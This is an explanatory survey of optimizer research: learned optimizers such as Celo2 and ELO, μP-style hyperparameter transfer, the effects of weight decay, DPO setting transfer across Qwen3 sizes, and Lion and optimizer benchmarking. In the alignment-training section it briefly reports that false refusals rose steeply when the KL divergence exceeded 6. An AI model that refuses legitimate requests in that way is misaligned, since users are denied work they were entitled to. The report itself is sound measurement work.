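Celo2's meta-training used the same four image tasks as Celo's, with runs of 100 to 2,000 steps, and took 4.5 hours on one GPU. VeLO's took 4,000 TPU-months, or about 2.9 million chip-hours. Some of the reduction in compute comes from a version of evolution strategies that updates the optimizer every 50 steps instead of once per run. It keeps a running total of the noise it has added, which avoids the bias that normally comes from splitting runs into segments.

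With only four tasks, the search could easily find a rule that works only on those tasks. Task augmentation adds variety by drawing a random factor $\tau$ between 0.001 and 1,000 for each run. The program divides the starting weights by $\tau$, then multiplies them by $\tau$ whenever the network uses them. This keeps the network's initial output the same but changes the size of the stored weights and their gradients. If $\tau$ is 100, the weights are 100 times smaller and the gradients 100 times larger.

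Celo2 rescales its inputs, so the tiny network can't detect these differences in overall size. The augmentation probably works by varying the step size relative to the weights. A rule that succeeds across that range can't depend on one step size. *Celo2* reports that rules meta-trained this way tolerate higher learning rates.

### The 1.3-billion-weight run

The largest test was training a model with the dimensions of GPT-3 XL, a 2020 OpenAI language model with 24 layers and 1.3 billion weights. *Celo2* describes this task as six orders of magnitude larger than the meta-training tasks. That figure is consistent with comparing the number of weights, since a classifier with 64 inputs, 32 hidden units and 10 outputs has about 2,400. The gap in training compute is nearly eleven orders of magnitude.

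The model trained for roughly 12,000 steps on about 13 billion tokens, half the usual allowance of 20 tokens per weight. The team tried seven learning rates and three values of weight decay for Celo2. For AdamW, they started from settings that earlier researchers had found with larger searches and tried more values of weight decay. VeLO ran with its built-in schedule. Celo2 trained stably and finished with a lower loss than AdamW or VeLO, though the paper shows the margin only as a gap between curves.

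Celo2 also handled longer runs than those in its meta-training. It trained a vision transformer for 50,000 steps, 25 times the length of its longest meta-training run, and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps, even though VeLO's meta-training had included vision transformers and runs of up to 200,000 steps. In training with the reinforcement learning method PPO on three Atari games, Celo2 roughly matched a tuned AdamW, while VeLO stalled at a much lower score, as it had with the simulated robot.

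### ELO and long runs

Huang and colleagues kept Celo2's architecture and changed how they meta-trained it. They wanted the search to practice more on late steps, which inherit the errors of all earlier updates. If $\phi^{m}$ stands for the model's weights at step $m$, their distance from the ideal weights is roughly

$$\phi^{m} - \phi^{m}_{\mathrm{ideal}} \approx \sum_{n<m} K_{n\to m}\, e_n$$

where $e_n$ is the error at step $n$ and $K_{n\to m}$ describes how that error carries forward.

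Their method, efficient long-horizon learning (ELO), saves the state of each run at its lowest loss, just before progress stalls or reverses. The next run has an 80 percent chance of starting from that state. Each run is short, but a chain of them can cover tens of thousands of steps.

On its own, this made meta-training unstable, because an untrained optimizer faced the hardest parts of a run too early. Huang and colleagues therefore added a hand-designed optimizer as a teacher. At first the teacher makes all the updates, and the learned optimizer is trained to match their direction and length. Gradually, its own updates replace the teacher's, and the task loss replaces the matching objective. The whole process takes less than seven hours on one H100 GPU.

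ELO helped most with an older learned optimizer that does not normalize its outputs. The accuracy of a vision transformer trained with that optimizer rose from 32.1 to 75.2 percent, compared with 74.0 percent for AdamW. With Celo2, accuracy rose only from 75.9 to 76.4 percent. Models trained with the learned optimizers overfitted under the image distortions that suited AdamW and needed stronger distortions.

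On language models with 30 and 124 million weights, ELO-Celo2 reached a lower loss than AdamW, Muon and the original Celo2. At 1.3 billion weights it still beat the original Celo2 but lost its advantage over Muon, which did best. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones, and suggest adding μP.

The 80 percent setting also shows how small tests can mislead people designing a search. On the team's intermediate test, a small image classifier, restarting from saved states 10 percent of the time gave the lowest loss. The team chose 80 percent because it worked better on the 124-million-weight language model.

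### A general rule or hand-built structure

Celo2 may transfer to larger models because the search found a rule that works on almost any network, or because normalization, orthogonalization and a hand-tuned learning rate would make nearly any sensible rule transfer. *Celo2* removed or changed parts of Celo2-base, retuned the learning rate each time, and measured the 30-million-weight language model's loss on held-out text.

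| Version of Celo2-base | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3.812 |
| No normalization of outputs | 3.961 |
| Normalization added only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| No task augmentation | 4.417 |
| Four units per hidden layer instead of eight | 4.128 |
| 32 units per hidden layer | 3.869 |
| Second learned output that scales the step | 3.900 |

Several of these results favor built-in structure. The optimizer got slightly worse when its tiny network had more capacity or when it learned the size of its steps. But task augmentation made the biggest difference, and it affects only the learned rule. With the same normalization but a poorly learned rule, the loss was 0.6 higher. Normalization helped only when it was present during meta-training, so it seems to both guide the search toward a better rule and control the rule's output.

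A comparison with Muon comes closest to isolating what the learned rule contributes. One variant of Celo2 differs from Muon only in orthogonalizing the tiny network's output instead of a running average of the gradient. On the model with 124 million weights, this variant reached a loss of 3.3559 and Muon reached 3.3564. Two versions of Celo2 that differ in one hand-set multiplier had losses 0.012 apart, more than 20 times that gap. The search found a rule about as good as the running average people already used. Huang and colleagues' larger test suggests that the learned rule's successor falls behind at 1.3 billion weights.

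ELO's effect on the older optimizer is better evidence for learning, since accuracy more than doubled while the update formula stayed the same. Even there, the teacher was AdamW, an optimizer designed by people. Although Celo2's learned rule was not trained on language modeling, its designers also used results from a language model to choose several settings, such as the size of the tiny network.

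The evidence suggests that these optimizers stay stable on large models mainly because of their structure. The search finds a good rule within that structure, but at the largest size tested, that rule is little or no better than the best hand-designed one.

That size is 1.3 billion weights for both Celo2 and ELO-Celo2, and neither run used more than 13 billion tokens. Celo2's best learning rate there was the second lowest of the seven tried, so a much larger model might need one outside that range. The Celo2 language-model runs used 32-bit numbers to keep rounding problems out of the experiment, although a vision transformer trained without trouble at 16 bits. Large language models usually train at lower precision, and limited precision contributed to VeLO's divergence at 100 million weights. All of these tests started from random weights, so it is unknown how the optimizers would behave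 in fine-tuning or alignment training.

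## Hyperparameter transfer from small to large models

Users of Celo2 have to search for the learning rate again at each model size. With hand-designed optimizers, developers can often avoid this by tuning the learning rate and similar settings on a small proxy model, then rescaling them by a fixed rule for the large one. This kind of transfer has much better theory behind it than learned optimizers do. The best-known rule is μP, which Thérien and colleagues built into their learned optimizers.

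### Why the best learning rate moves with width

A parametrization is a set of rules for how a network's starting weights and learning rates depend on its width. The standard parametrization, which is the default in common software, gives wider layers smaller random starting weights but uses the same learning rate for all layers, regardless of width.

Take one unit in a hidden layer with $n$ inputs, each typically about 1 in size. Its output is

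$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j x_j$$

The starting weights are random with variance $1/n$, so a typical weight has size $1/\sqrt{n}$. The terms of the sum have random signs and mostly cancel, so the sum has a typical size of $\sqrt{n} \times 1/\sqrt{n} = 1$ at any width.

Updates do not cancel like this. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$, the gradient for $w_j$ is $\delta x_j$. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so it moves every weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, in the direction opposite to the gradient. On the same example, the unit's output then changes by

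$$\Delta h = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Delta w_j\, x_j \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\delta) \sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_j| = -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\delta)\; n\,\overline{|x|}$$

where $\overline{|x|}$ is the average size of an input. All $n$ terms have the same sign, so the change grows in proportion to the width. If the learning rate is $\eta = c/n$, the $n$ cancels, and each update changes the output by about $c\,\overline{|x|}$ at every width.

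Suppose a learning rate of 0.01 is best at width 256. Width 4096 is 16 times as large, so the rule gives 0.01/16 = 0.000625. The unit's output starts at a size of about 1. With an average input size of 0.8, one step at width 256 changes that output by up to 0.01 × 256 × 0.8, or about 2. At width 4096, a learning rate of 0.01 could change it by up to 33, while a rate of 0.000625 could change it by up to about 2. These are upper limits, because a real batch contains many examples that pull the weights in different directions.

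Lowering the learning rate of the whole network would not solve the problem, because some layers don't sum over the width. A language model's input layer, the embedding, looks up one vector for each token. Changing its weights by $\eta$ changes each number in that vector by $\eta$, however wide the network is. With a single learning rate, developers of a wide model have to choose between hidden layers that change too fast and embeddings that barely learn.

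μP gives each type of layer its own rule. The table shows the rules for Adam when a network becomes $m$ times wider, with the example above in the last column.

| Layer | Variance of starting weights, standard | Variance of starting weights, μP | Adam learning rate, standard | Adam learning rate, μP | 0.01 at width 256 becomes, at width 4096 under μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (and all biases) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | 0.01 |
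| Hidden | divided by $m$ | divided by $m$ | unchanged | divided by $m$ | 0.000625 |
| Output | divided by $m$ | divided by $m^2$ | unchanged | divided by $m$ | 0.000625 |

μP starts the output layer with smaller weights because changes in the layer below can align with those weights and add up instead of canceling. In Transformers, μP also changes attention, the operation that lets each token draw on other tokens. Each attention score comes from multiplying two vectors of length $d$ entry by entry and summing the results. μP divides this sum by $d$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$ because training aligns the two vectors.

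### From equal updates to a stable optimum

Updates of equal size do not guarantee that the best learning rate stays the same. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang et al., 2022), which derived the rules for Adam, explains how the two are connected with an analogy. Suppose we pick a multiplier $c$ for the sum of $n$ random numbers so that the result scores well on a fixed test. The best $c$ for 100 numbers is wrong for 10,000, because the sum is typically ten times larger. But if $c = \alpha/\sqrt{n}$, the best $\alpha$ hardly changes, since by the central limit theorem the scaled sum has almost the same distribution for any large $n$.

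μP does for a network what $\alpha$ does for the sum. As the network widens, its activations and their updates approach fixed limits, so the curve of final loss against learning rate approaches a fixed curve, and the lowest point of that curve settles too. The argument doesn't tell anyone how wide the proxy has to be.

In a test with small image classifiers, the best learning rate under the standard parametrization shifted by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8192. At the largest width, the smallest model's best rate gave very bad results or made training diverge. Under μP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at width 8192.

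### The 6.7-billion-weight test

Yang and colleagues call the procedure μTransfer. For their largest test, they took a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, 32 layers and a width of 4096. Shrinking the width to 256 gave a proxy with about 40 million weights. They ran a random search on the proxy and copied the best settings to the large model. The search used about 7 percent as much compute as pretraining the large model once.

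The large model reached a loss of 1.98 on held-out text, compared with 2.03 for a model that the team retrained with GPT-3's original settings. It performed about as well on downstream tasks as OpenAI's published model with 13 billion weights.

Some of that margin may have other causes. The retrained baseline used a different form of attention by mistake. The μTransfer run also diverged often because of numerical problems, so the team switched it to 32-bit numbers, while the baseline used 16-bit ones. Nobody tuned the 6.7-billion-weight model directly, so the test shows that the copied settings were good but not how close they were to the best.

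A smaller experiment compared tuning on a proxy with tuning directly on the target, a translation model with 40 million weights. The same amount of compute allowed 64 trials on a proxy a quarter as wide or 5 trials on the model itself. The proxy's settings gave a median translation score of 35.33, and direct tuning gave 35.00. Copying settings without μP caused training to diverge, both on this model and on BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights.

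Yang and colleagues did not expect regularization settings, such as dropout and weight decay, to transfer, because the best values depend on the amount of data as well as the model's size. They also warned that μTransfer may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets, where the model with the lowest training loss may not perform best on new data.

### Fast transfer

These tests succeeded, but Yang and colleagues could not explain why the best learning rate settles before the loss as models get wider. A useful proxy has to be wide enough for its best learning rate to have settled, but its loss must still be well above the large model's, or there would be no reason to train the large model.

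Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, made the question precise. Let $\varphi_n(\nu)$ be the final loss at width $n$ with setting $\nu$, measured before the rule rescales it for width, and let $\nu^*_n$ be the best setting at that width. They compare three gaps:

$$a_n = |\varphi_n(\nu^*_n) - \varphi_\infty(\nu^*_\infty)|, \qquad b_n = |\nu^*_n - \nu^*_\infty|, \qquad c_n = \varphi_\infty(\nu^*_n) - \varphi_\infty(\nu^*_\infty)$$

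For a network of width $n$, let $a_n$ be how much further its loss would fall with unlimited width. Let $b_n$ be the distance between its best hyperparameter setting and the best setting at infinite width, and let $c_n$ be the loss added by using the width-$n$ setting on an infinitely wide network. The loss is approximately quadratic near its minimum, so $c_n$ is proportional to $b_n^2$. Transfer is fast if $c_n$ shrinks faster than $a_n$ as $n$ grows. If $a_n$ falls as $n^{-\alpha}$ and $b_n$ as $n^{-\beta}$, this requires $\beta > \alpha/2$.

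Ghosh and colleagues prove that the same condition determines whether a proxy saves compute in a grid search. For example, suppose the compute of one run grows as $n^2$, there is one setting to tune, and $\alpha = 1$. Tuning the full-size model directly shrinks the distance from the ideal loss as $F^{-0.4}$, where $F$ is total compute. With $\beta = 1$, tuning on a proxy improves this to $F^{-0.5}$, so a hundred times more compute reduces the distance tenfold instead of about sixfold. With $\beta = 1/2$, the proxy also gives $F^{-0.4}$, so it has no advantage.

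μP does not ensure that $\beta$ is large enough. In one synthetic task, a two-layer network had to tell whether a point in 64 dimensions lies inside a ball. Its best learning rate under μP kept drifting as the network widened, and $b_n$ shrank only about as fast as $\sqrt{a_n}$, the borderline case in which a proxy gains nothing. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the task is to blame, since only very wide two-layer networks can represent the ball well. In another synthetic task, the best learning rate changed abruptly at width 8192, and the earlier value was clearly worse for wider networks. A team that had checked several widths below 8192 would have had no warning.

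Learning rates transferred better in language models. With Adam and μP, the best learning rate for a four-layer Transformer of width 128 was essentially the best at width 2048 too, even though the loss was still improving with width. To find out why, Ghosh and colleagues split the loss reduction at each step by direction in weight space. Most of the reduction came from a small number of directions in each layer, and their contribution was almost the same at every width. The additional gains in wider networks came mainly from the remaining directions, where the learning rate matters less.

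Muon spread the loss reduction over many more directions, and at large widths the learning rate tuned at width 128 did noticeably worse than the best one. Celo2 also orthogonalizes its updates, so its users might still need to do some retuning even with μP.

### The embedding layer

μP changes several things at once, and Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested which of them matter. They trained GPT-style models 128 to 2048 units wide for 10,000 steps with AdamW. Their version of the standard parametrization already divides the learning rate of every layer by the width. That leaves four differences from μP, in the learning rates of the embedding and the normalization layers, the starting weights of the output layer, and the scaling of attention. They tried all 16 combinations.

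The embedding's learning rate accounted for most of μP's advantage. Once Kalra and Barkeshli stopped dividing that rate by the width, the standard parameterization transferred about as well as μP. When they lowered the embedding's learning rate in μP, training became unstable, as it had in the standard parameterization. One would normally expect slow learning in one layer to waste time rather than destabilize the network. The harm came mostly from early in training, and raising the embedding's learning rate during that period removed the instability.

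The result supports the argument from the table that hidden layers need smaller steps as they widen but embeddings don't. Some of the other rules also look unnecessary, at least for this architecture. The output layer's starting weights had a negligible effect on transfer. Attention scaling was harder to interpret, because adding μP's version to the standard parametrization and removing it from μP both made transfer more fragile. Kalra and Barkeshli ran each configuration only once, on a single dataset, with models of up to about 1 billion weights.

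### Weight decay over long runs

The derivation of the $1/n$ rule describes the first few steps. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured what happens afterwards in language models trained on up to 20 billion tokens. For a layer with weights $W$ and outputs $Y$, they write

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta Y\rVert}{\lVert Y\rVert} = \frac{\alpha_{\Delta W}}{\alpha_W}\;\frac{\lVert \Delta W\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert}$$

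where $\alpha_{\Delta W}$ and $\alpha_W$ measure how closely the update and the weights line up with the layer's inputs. μP assumes that updates line up fully and weights only by chance, so that the ratio of the two grows as $\sqrt{n}$. Kosson and colleagues found that this holds only briefly. The ratio then dropped to about 1 in narrow and wide networks alike.

Batch size is a large part of the explanation. An update combines contributions from every token in the batch. A token's own contribution lines up with its input, while each other token's contribution lines up only by chance and, in a layer with $n$ inputs, is weaker by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. In a batch of $B$ tokens, these chance contributions together are about $\sqrt{B/n}$ times as large as the token's own. The batches had 1,048,576 tokens and the widest layers had 6,144 inputs, so in this simplified picture the other tokens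 contribute about 13 times as much as the token itself. The theory behind μP covers the opposite case, in which width grows without limit while the batch size stays fixed.

If the ratio is 1 at every width, wide and narrow networks should change their weights by the same fraction at each step. μP makes the fraction smaller in wide networks, and weight decay can undo this. At each step, AdamW multiplies the weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight-decay setting. The shrinking and the updates eventually balance, and the relative update size becomes proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$.

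In the earlier example, the learning rate falls from 0.01 to 0.000625. If $\lambda$ stays at 0.1, the product $\eta\lambda$ falls by a factor of 16, and the wide network's relative updates are a quarter as large. "Independent" weight decay raises $\lambda$ to 1.6, which keeps the product and the relative updates the same and therefore cancels μP's correction for most of the run. In the experiments, learning rates still transferred well with independent weight decay, but they transferred poorly on longer runs with ordinary weight decay.

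Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mostly works as an extra warmup, a period of small steps at the start of training. They partly replaced μP with an exponential warmup, although this sometimes needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates.

Short experiments can miss the role of weight decay. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, removing weight decay changed the loss by at most 0.4 percent, but the runs lasted only 2,000 steps, too few for weight decay to take effect. Kosson and colleagues suggest that optimizers like Muon could avoid the problem, because the alignment of their updates may stay constant. But in the small Transformers that Ghosh and colleagues trained, hyperparameters transferred worse with Muon than with Adam.

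### Depth, batch size and duration

The original theory covers only changes in width, with the dataset and number of steps fixed. In experiments, Yang and colleagues found that settings also mostly carried over to deeper networks, larger batches and longer runs if the proxy was not too small. They suggest a width of 256, four layers, batches of 32 sequences and 5,000 steps as a rough minimum. However, the best size for the starting weights did not carry over well to deeper networks, and transfer across depth failed altogether in Transformers that normalize after each block instead of before it.

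Later researchers derived rules for depth that scale down each layer's contribution as the number of layers grows. Training duration is harder to handle. Making a model ten times wider at fixed depth gives it about a hundred times as many weights, so at 20 tokens per weight and a fixed batch size, it trains for about a hundred times as many steps. Kalra and Barkeshli found that without weight decay, a slightly wrong learning rate did less harm as models trained this way got wider. Strong weight decay removed most of this benefit. A different rule for weight decay reduced the drift in the best learning rate but did not fully solve the problem.

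Transfer can also work where the theory doesn't apply. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* studied models that mix Transformer layers with state-space layers, which process text through a running memory and fall outside μP's assumptions. Under ordinary μP, the best learning rate stayed the same from width 256 to 1024 in all seven architectures, and in further tests at up to 32 layers. The learning rates tested were about a factor of three apart, so the study could have missed smaller shifts. A rule derived for state-space layers did worse than ordinary μP.

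All the tested parametrizations, including μP, the one that transferred well, failed the usual diagnostic, which compares how much activations change at different widths after a few training steps. For these models, a developer would have had to compare full learning-rate sweeps to find out that μP worked.

### A fitted formula at larger scale

Instead of deriving a rule, developers can measure the best learning rate in many smaller runs and fit a formula. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared this approach with μTransfer on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. From models with 550 million to 3 billion weights they obtained

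$$\eta^{*} \propto N_p^{-0.22}\, D^{-0.35}$$

where $N_p$ is again the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. Ten times as many weights thus lower the best learning rate by about 40 percent, and ten times as much data lowers it by about 55 percent.

For μTransfer, the team tuned a 2-billion-weight proxy model, added rules for depth and weight decay, and took the rule for training duration from Mlodozeniec and colleagues. They used both μTransfer and the fitted formula to train models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. The fitted formula gave better results on knowledge tests at both sizes. After a further training stage on higher-quality text, the 4-billion-weight model trained with the formula scored 43.5 percent on MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam, compared with 42.2 percent for the μTransfer model. On a similar Chinese exam, the scores were 42.8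 and 40.6.

This is a lost benefit, and it showed only because the team had trained both versions at full size.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the result partly to newer architectures. Their models use QK-norm, which normalizes the two vectors that attention compares and so stops the growth in attention scores that μP was meant to prevent. When they left QK-norm out of the calculation, the growth reappeared.

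Zhou and colleagues also found almost no benefit from giving separate learning rates to the embedding and other parts of the model, which seems to contradict Kalra and Barkeshli. The range of widths may explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues kept the ratio of width to depth constant, so the width probably less than doubled between 550 million and 3 billion weights. Kalra and Barkeshli's models differed sixteenfold in width, so a mistake in the embedding's scaling could grow much larger.

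The comparison tested μP together with several extensions, so it can't show which rule was at fault. It also covered only mixture-of-experts models with one type of learning-rate schedule. The fitted formula depends on the data and architecture used to fit it.

### Settings for alignment training

These learning-rate rules all aim to predict where the loss is lowest, and a setting with a different purpose may need its own rule. *σTransfer* (Bergna, Ruiz Mazo et al., 2026) studies the prior precision, which controls how much uncertainty a statistical method assigns to a trained network's predictions. Its best value changed with network width even under μP. The paper derives a separate scaling rule, which allowed a value chosen on a 1-billion-weight model to be used on a 7-billion-weight model with almost no loss in the quality of the predicted probabilities. The smaller model could also be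 used to help decide when the larger one should decline to answer.

Alignment training has an important setting of this kind, the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started from. In reinforcement learning with this penalty, the model is trained to increase

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where $r$ is the reward and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. Developers may choose $\beta$ for its effect on behavior. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) describes tuning it to keep the divergence below 6, because false refusals rose steeply above that. μP has no rule for $\beta$, and nothing in its derivation implies that one value would limit refusals equally well in a small and a large model.

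*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference data without a separate reward model. DPO has its own $\beta$, which balances fitting the preferences against staying close to the starting model. The team tried nine combinations of $\beta$ and the learning rate on all five sizes of the Qwen3 language model from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, with extra combinations at some sizes. They copied settings between sizes without a scaling rule like μP.

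On chat benchmarks, the ranking of the nine combinations of settings was similar for the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-weight models, and it was also similar among the three larger models. Every correlation between a small model and a larger one was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72, so settings that suited small models tended to be bad for large ones. On all benchmarks combined, the best combination at 1.7 billion weights was the worst of the nine at 4 billion. At 4 billion weights, the worst settings left the model with lower chat ratings than it had before DPO.

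Some of the disagreement at the smallest size may be noise. Two AI judges gave conflicting rankings of the settings for the 0.6-billion-weight model, though they agreed closely at 1.7 billion weights and above. Each combination also had only one training run.

Even without a change in model size, loss was a poor predictor of benchmark results. Across the five models, the correlation between low loss on held-out preference data and good benchmark results was only 0.10 to 0.18, depending on the group of benchmarks. At 0.6 billion weights, the settings with the lowest loss had the worst chat results. Even a theory that perfectly predicted the lowest DPO loss would therefore not be enough for developers to choose settings.

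The benchmarks cover chat quality, reasoning, following instructions and truthfulness, but not refusals or harmful requests. The study also doesn't cover reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It shows that copying DPO settings between model sizes is unreliable for general quality, but leaves open whether safety behavior would be more or less sensitive to those settings.

Mahadik and colleagues had more success choosing settings with short runs on the target model. At 4 billion weights, the combination that led after 30 percent of training was also the best at the end. Fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than pretraining, so developers can sometimes tune at full size. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), for example, reports sweeps over the learning rate, KL penalty and batch size for DPO, including results for a 70-billion-weight model.

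## Pretraining changes chosen on small models

Scaling rules such as μP transfer a chosen method's settings from small models to larger ones. Developers also use small models to choose the method, for example when they consider replacing AdamW. Researchers have checked several such choices at larger scale, including Lion, an optimizer found by evolutionary search.

### How evolution produced Lion

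In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for optimizers written as short programs. Each program receives a weight, its gradient and the learning rate, and outputs a change to the weight. It can also store two running quantities. The search started from a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. In each cycle it picked two programs at random, copied the better one, and inserted, deleted or altered one line of the copy. The altered copy then replaced the oldest program.

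The team scored programs on proxy tasks, which were small versions of real training problems that took less than 20 minutes on one chip. The best of two million programs from random search was much worse than AdamW on these tasks. Evolutionary search found programs that beat AdamW, even after the team tuned AdamW's constants with four times as much compute as the evolutionary search used.

The winning program was cluttered. Three of its lines, for instance, together divided a number by the square root of its own square, which just gives the number's sign. Chen and colleagues deleted whatever made little difference and rewrote the rest by hand. The result was Lion:

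$$u_t = \mathrm{sign}\big(\beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t\big)$$

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,(u_t + \lambda w_{t-1}), \qquad m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $g$ its gradient, $m$ a running average of past gradients, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. By default $\beta_1$ is 0.9 and $\beta_2$ is 0.99. Apart from weight decay, every weight moves by $\eta$ at each step, whether its gradient is 0.5 or 0.0005. Lion also uses less memory than Adam because it stores one running average per weight instead of two.

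### Selection in stages

The training problems that Chen and colleagues cared about could be more than 10,000 times larger than the proxies, and many proxy winners did not generalize. To study this, the team tracked the search's progress on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. Results on the larger task eventually got worse while the proxy score kept rising, which the team calls meta-overfitting. This began 15 percent of the way through one search and 90 percent of the way through another. Across 50 searches, those that began meta-overfitting later tended to produce programs that generalized better.

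Chen and colleagues therefore added a selection funnel. They tested programs with high proxy scores on a task ten times larger than the proxy. Only programs that beat the baseline there were tested on a task 100 times larger than the proxy. If 100 programs enter the funnel and ten survive the first stage, each stage uses about as much compute as 1,000 proxy runs. The search had already evaluated 20,000 to 30,000 programs, so the funnel adds relatively little compute. The largest targets are still more than 100 times larger than the funnel's last stage.

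### Lion on large language models

Vision transformers trained with Lion needed as little as a fifth of the pretraining compute to match the accuracy of those trained with AdamW. In the first language tests, on a collection of books, Lion was 1.5 times as fast as AdamW for a model with 336 million weights and twice as fast for one with 731 million, so its lead seemed to grow with model size.

Lion's lead disappeared in the largest language test. Chen and colleagues trained models with 1.1, 2.1 and 7.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens, and Lion's perplexity matched Adafactor's throughout training. The Lion models averaged 0.4 to 1.0 points higher on two groups of benchmarks, but the team considers perplexity arguably more reliable. They suspect that a better optimizer helps less when the dataset is very large and high-quality. Model size may not explain the lost lead, because the dataset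 and the baseline optimizer had also changed.

In most later benchmarks by other teams, Lion performs about as well as AdamW. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 124 million weights. With batches of 16,000 tokens, some optimizers beat AdamW, but Lion did not. With batches eight times larger, Lion did beat AdamW, at least in short runs. Lion uses only the sign of the gradient, which noise in a small batch can easily flip.

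Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned each optimizer separately in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* and found Lion at most 5 percent slower than AdamW, and sometimes faster. But its disadvantage grew with model size. Of the benefits Lion originally promised for language models, mainly the memory savings remain.

### How a weak baseline creates a winner

Lion is one of many optimizers that looked better in their first papers than in later tests. Wen and colleagues list a series of papers that claim speedups of 1.4 to 2 times or more over AdamW, few of which had led large developers to switch. They define the speedup as

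$$\frac{D_{\mathrm{AdamW}}(L)}{D_{\mathrm{new}}(L)}$$

where $D(L)$ is the number of training tokens an optimizer needs to reach the loss $L$.

This ratio is very sensitive to tuning because loss falls slowly as compute increases. If loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, a 2 percent difference in loss corresponds to about a 40 percent difference in compute (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*).

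Several papers that claimed large speedups took their AdamW baseline from the published GPT-3 recipe. When Wen and colleagues changed only that recipe's learning rate, AdamW trained a model with 100 million weights up to twice as fast. A new optimizer with no real advantage could therefore have seemed twice as fast if its designers had tuned it but not the baseline.

Comparing two optimizers at the same settings is also unfair if their best settings differ. Lion's best weight decay was about 0.6 and AdamW's about 0.1, so any shared value handicaps at least one. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) measured this effect for two versions of Muon that differ in how they apply weight decay. With shared settings, the older version needed 1.52 times as much compute as the newer one. After each was tuned separately, it needed 1.03 times as much.

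Poor tuning also distorted the trend. As the models grew eightfold, the newer version's lead shrank when both versions used the same settings but grew when each was tuned separately. These models were tiny, with at most 15 million active weights, so the lead may not keep growing at larger scale.

Stopping runs early creates false winners in another way. While the learning rate is high, the weights jump around and the loss stays above what the model could reach. Lowering the learning rate near the end of training reduces the loss by an amount that differs between optimizers. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross several times as the learning rate fell. In one of their examples, a different weight decay made the loss fall faster at first but level off at a higher value. A search that stopped candidates halfway to save compute would have kept this worse setting.

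### A speedup that shrank with size

To avoid these errors, Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights, trained on one to eight times the usual 20 tokens per weight. For each optimizer, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept the new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data, then for six more they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed across the first six.

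Full tuning at 1.2 billion weights would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used fitted formulas to extrapolate the settings for that size. When they ran a full sweep for AdamW at that size, no settings were more than 0.003 better than the extrapolated ones.

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and SOAP, treat each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting every weight separately. Their speedups were largest at 130 million weights and fell to around 1.3 times at the next two sizes and about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At that size, after 193 billion tokens, the Muon model averaged 66.98 percent on a set of benchmarks and the AdamW model 67.15. Curves fitted to the results predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

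The ranking also depended on the amount of data. Muon was the best optimizer up to four times the usual number of tokens per weight, but SOAP overtook it in longer runs. Developers often train well past the usual ratio, so a search run only at that ratio could select the wrong optimizer.

### Tests of Muon on larger models

Qiu and colleagues argue that the speedup doesn't have to shrink. They scaled learning rates with μP and made weight decay inversely proportional to width, and under these rules Muon and SOAP stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. Without the rules, the speedup quickly vanished. Wen and colleagues report checking the extrapolated settings only for AdamW, so Muon may have run with worse settings at 1.2 billion weights.

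A follow-up by some of the same researchers points to weight decay. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, again found a gain of only about 10 percent for Muon with ordinary weight decay at 1.2 billion weights. They then replaced weight decay with a method called Hyperball, which fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update:

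$$W_{t+1} = R\cdot \mathcal{N}\big(W_t - \eta_t R\,\mathcal{N}(u_t)\big), \qquad \mathcal{N}(X) = \frac{X}{\lVert X\rVert}$$

Here $u_t$ is the update that Muon or another optimizer computes, and $R$ is the size of the matrix at the start of training. Hyperball lets the developer set the relative size of updates directly with $\eta_t$, whereas ordinary weight decay controls it only indirectly, through the balance that Kosson and colleagues described.

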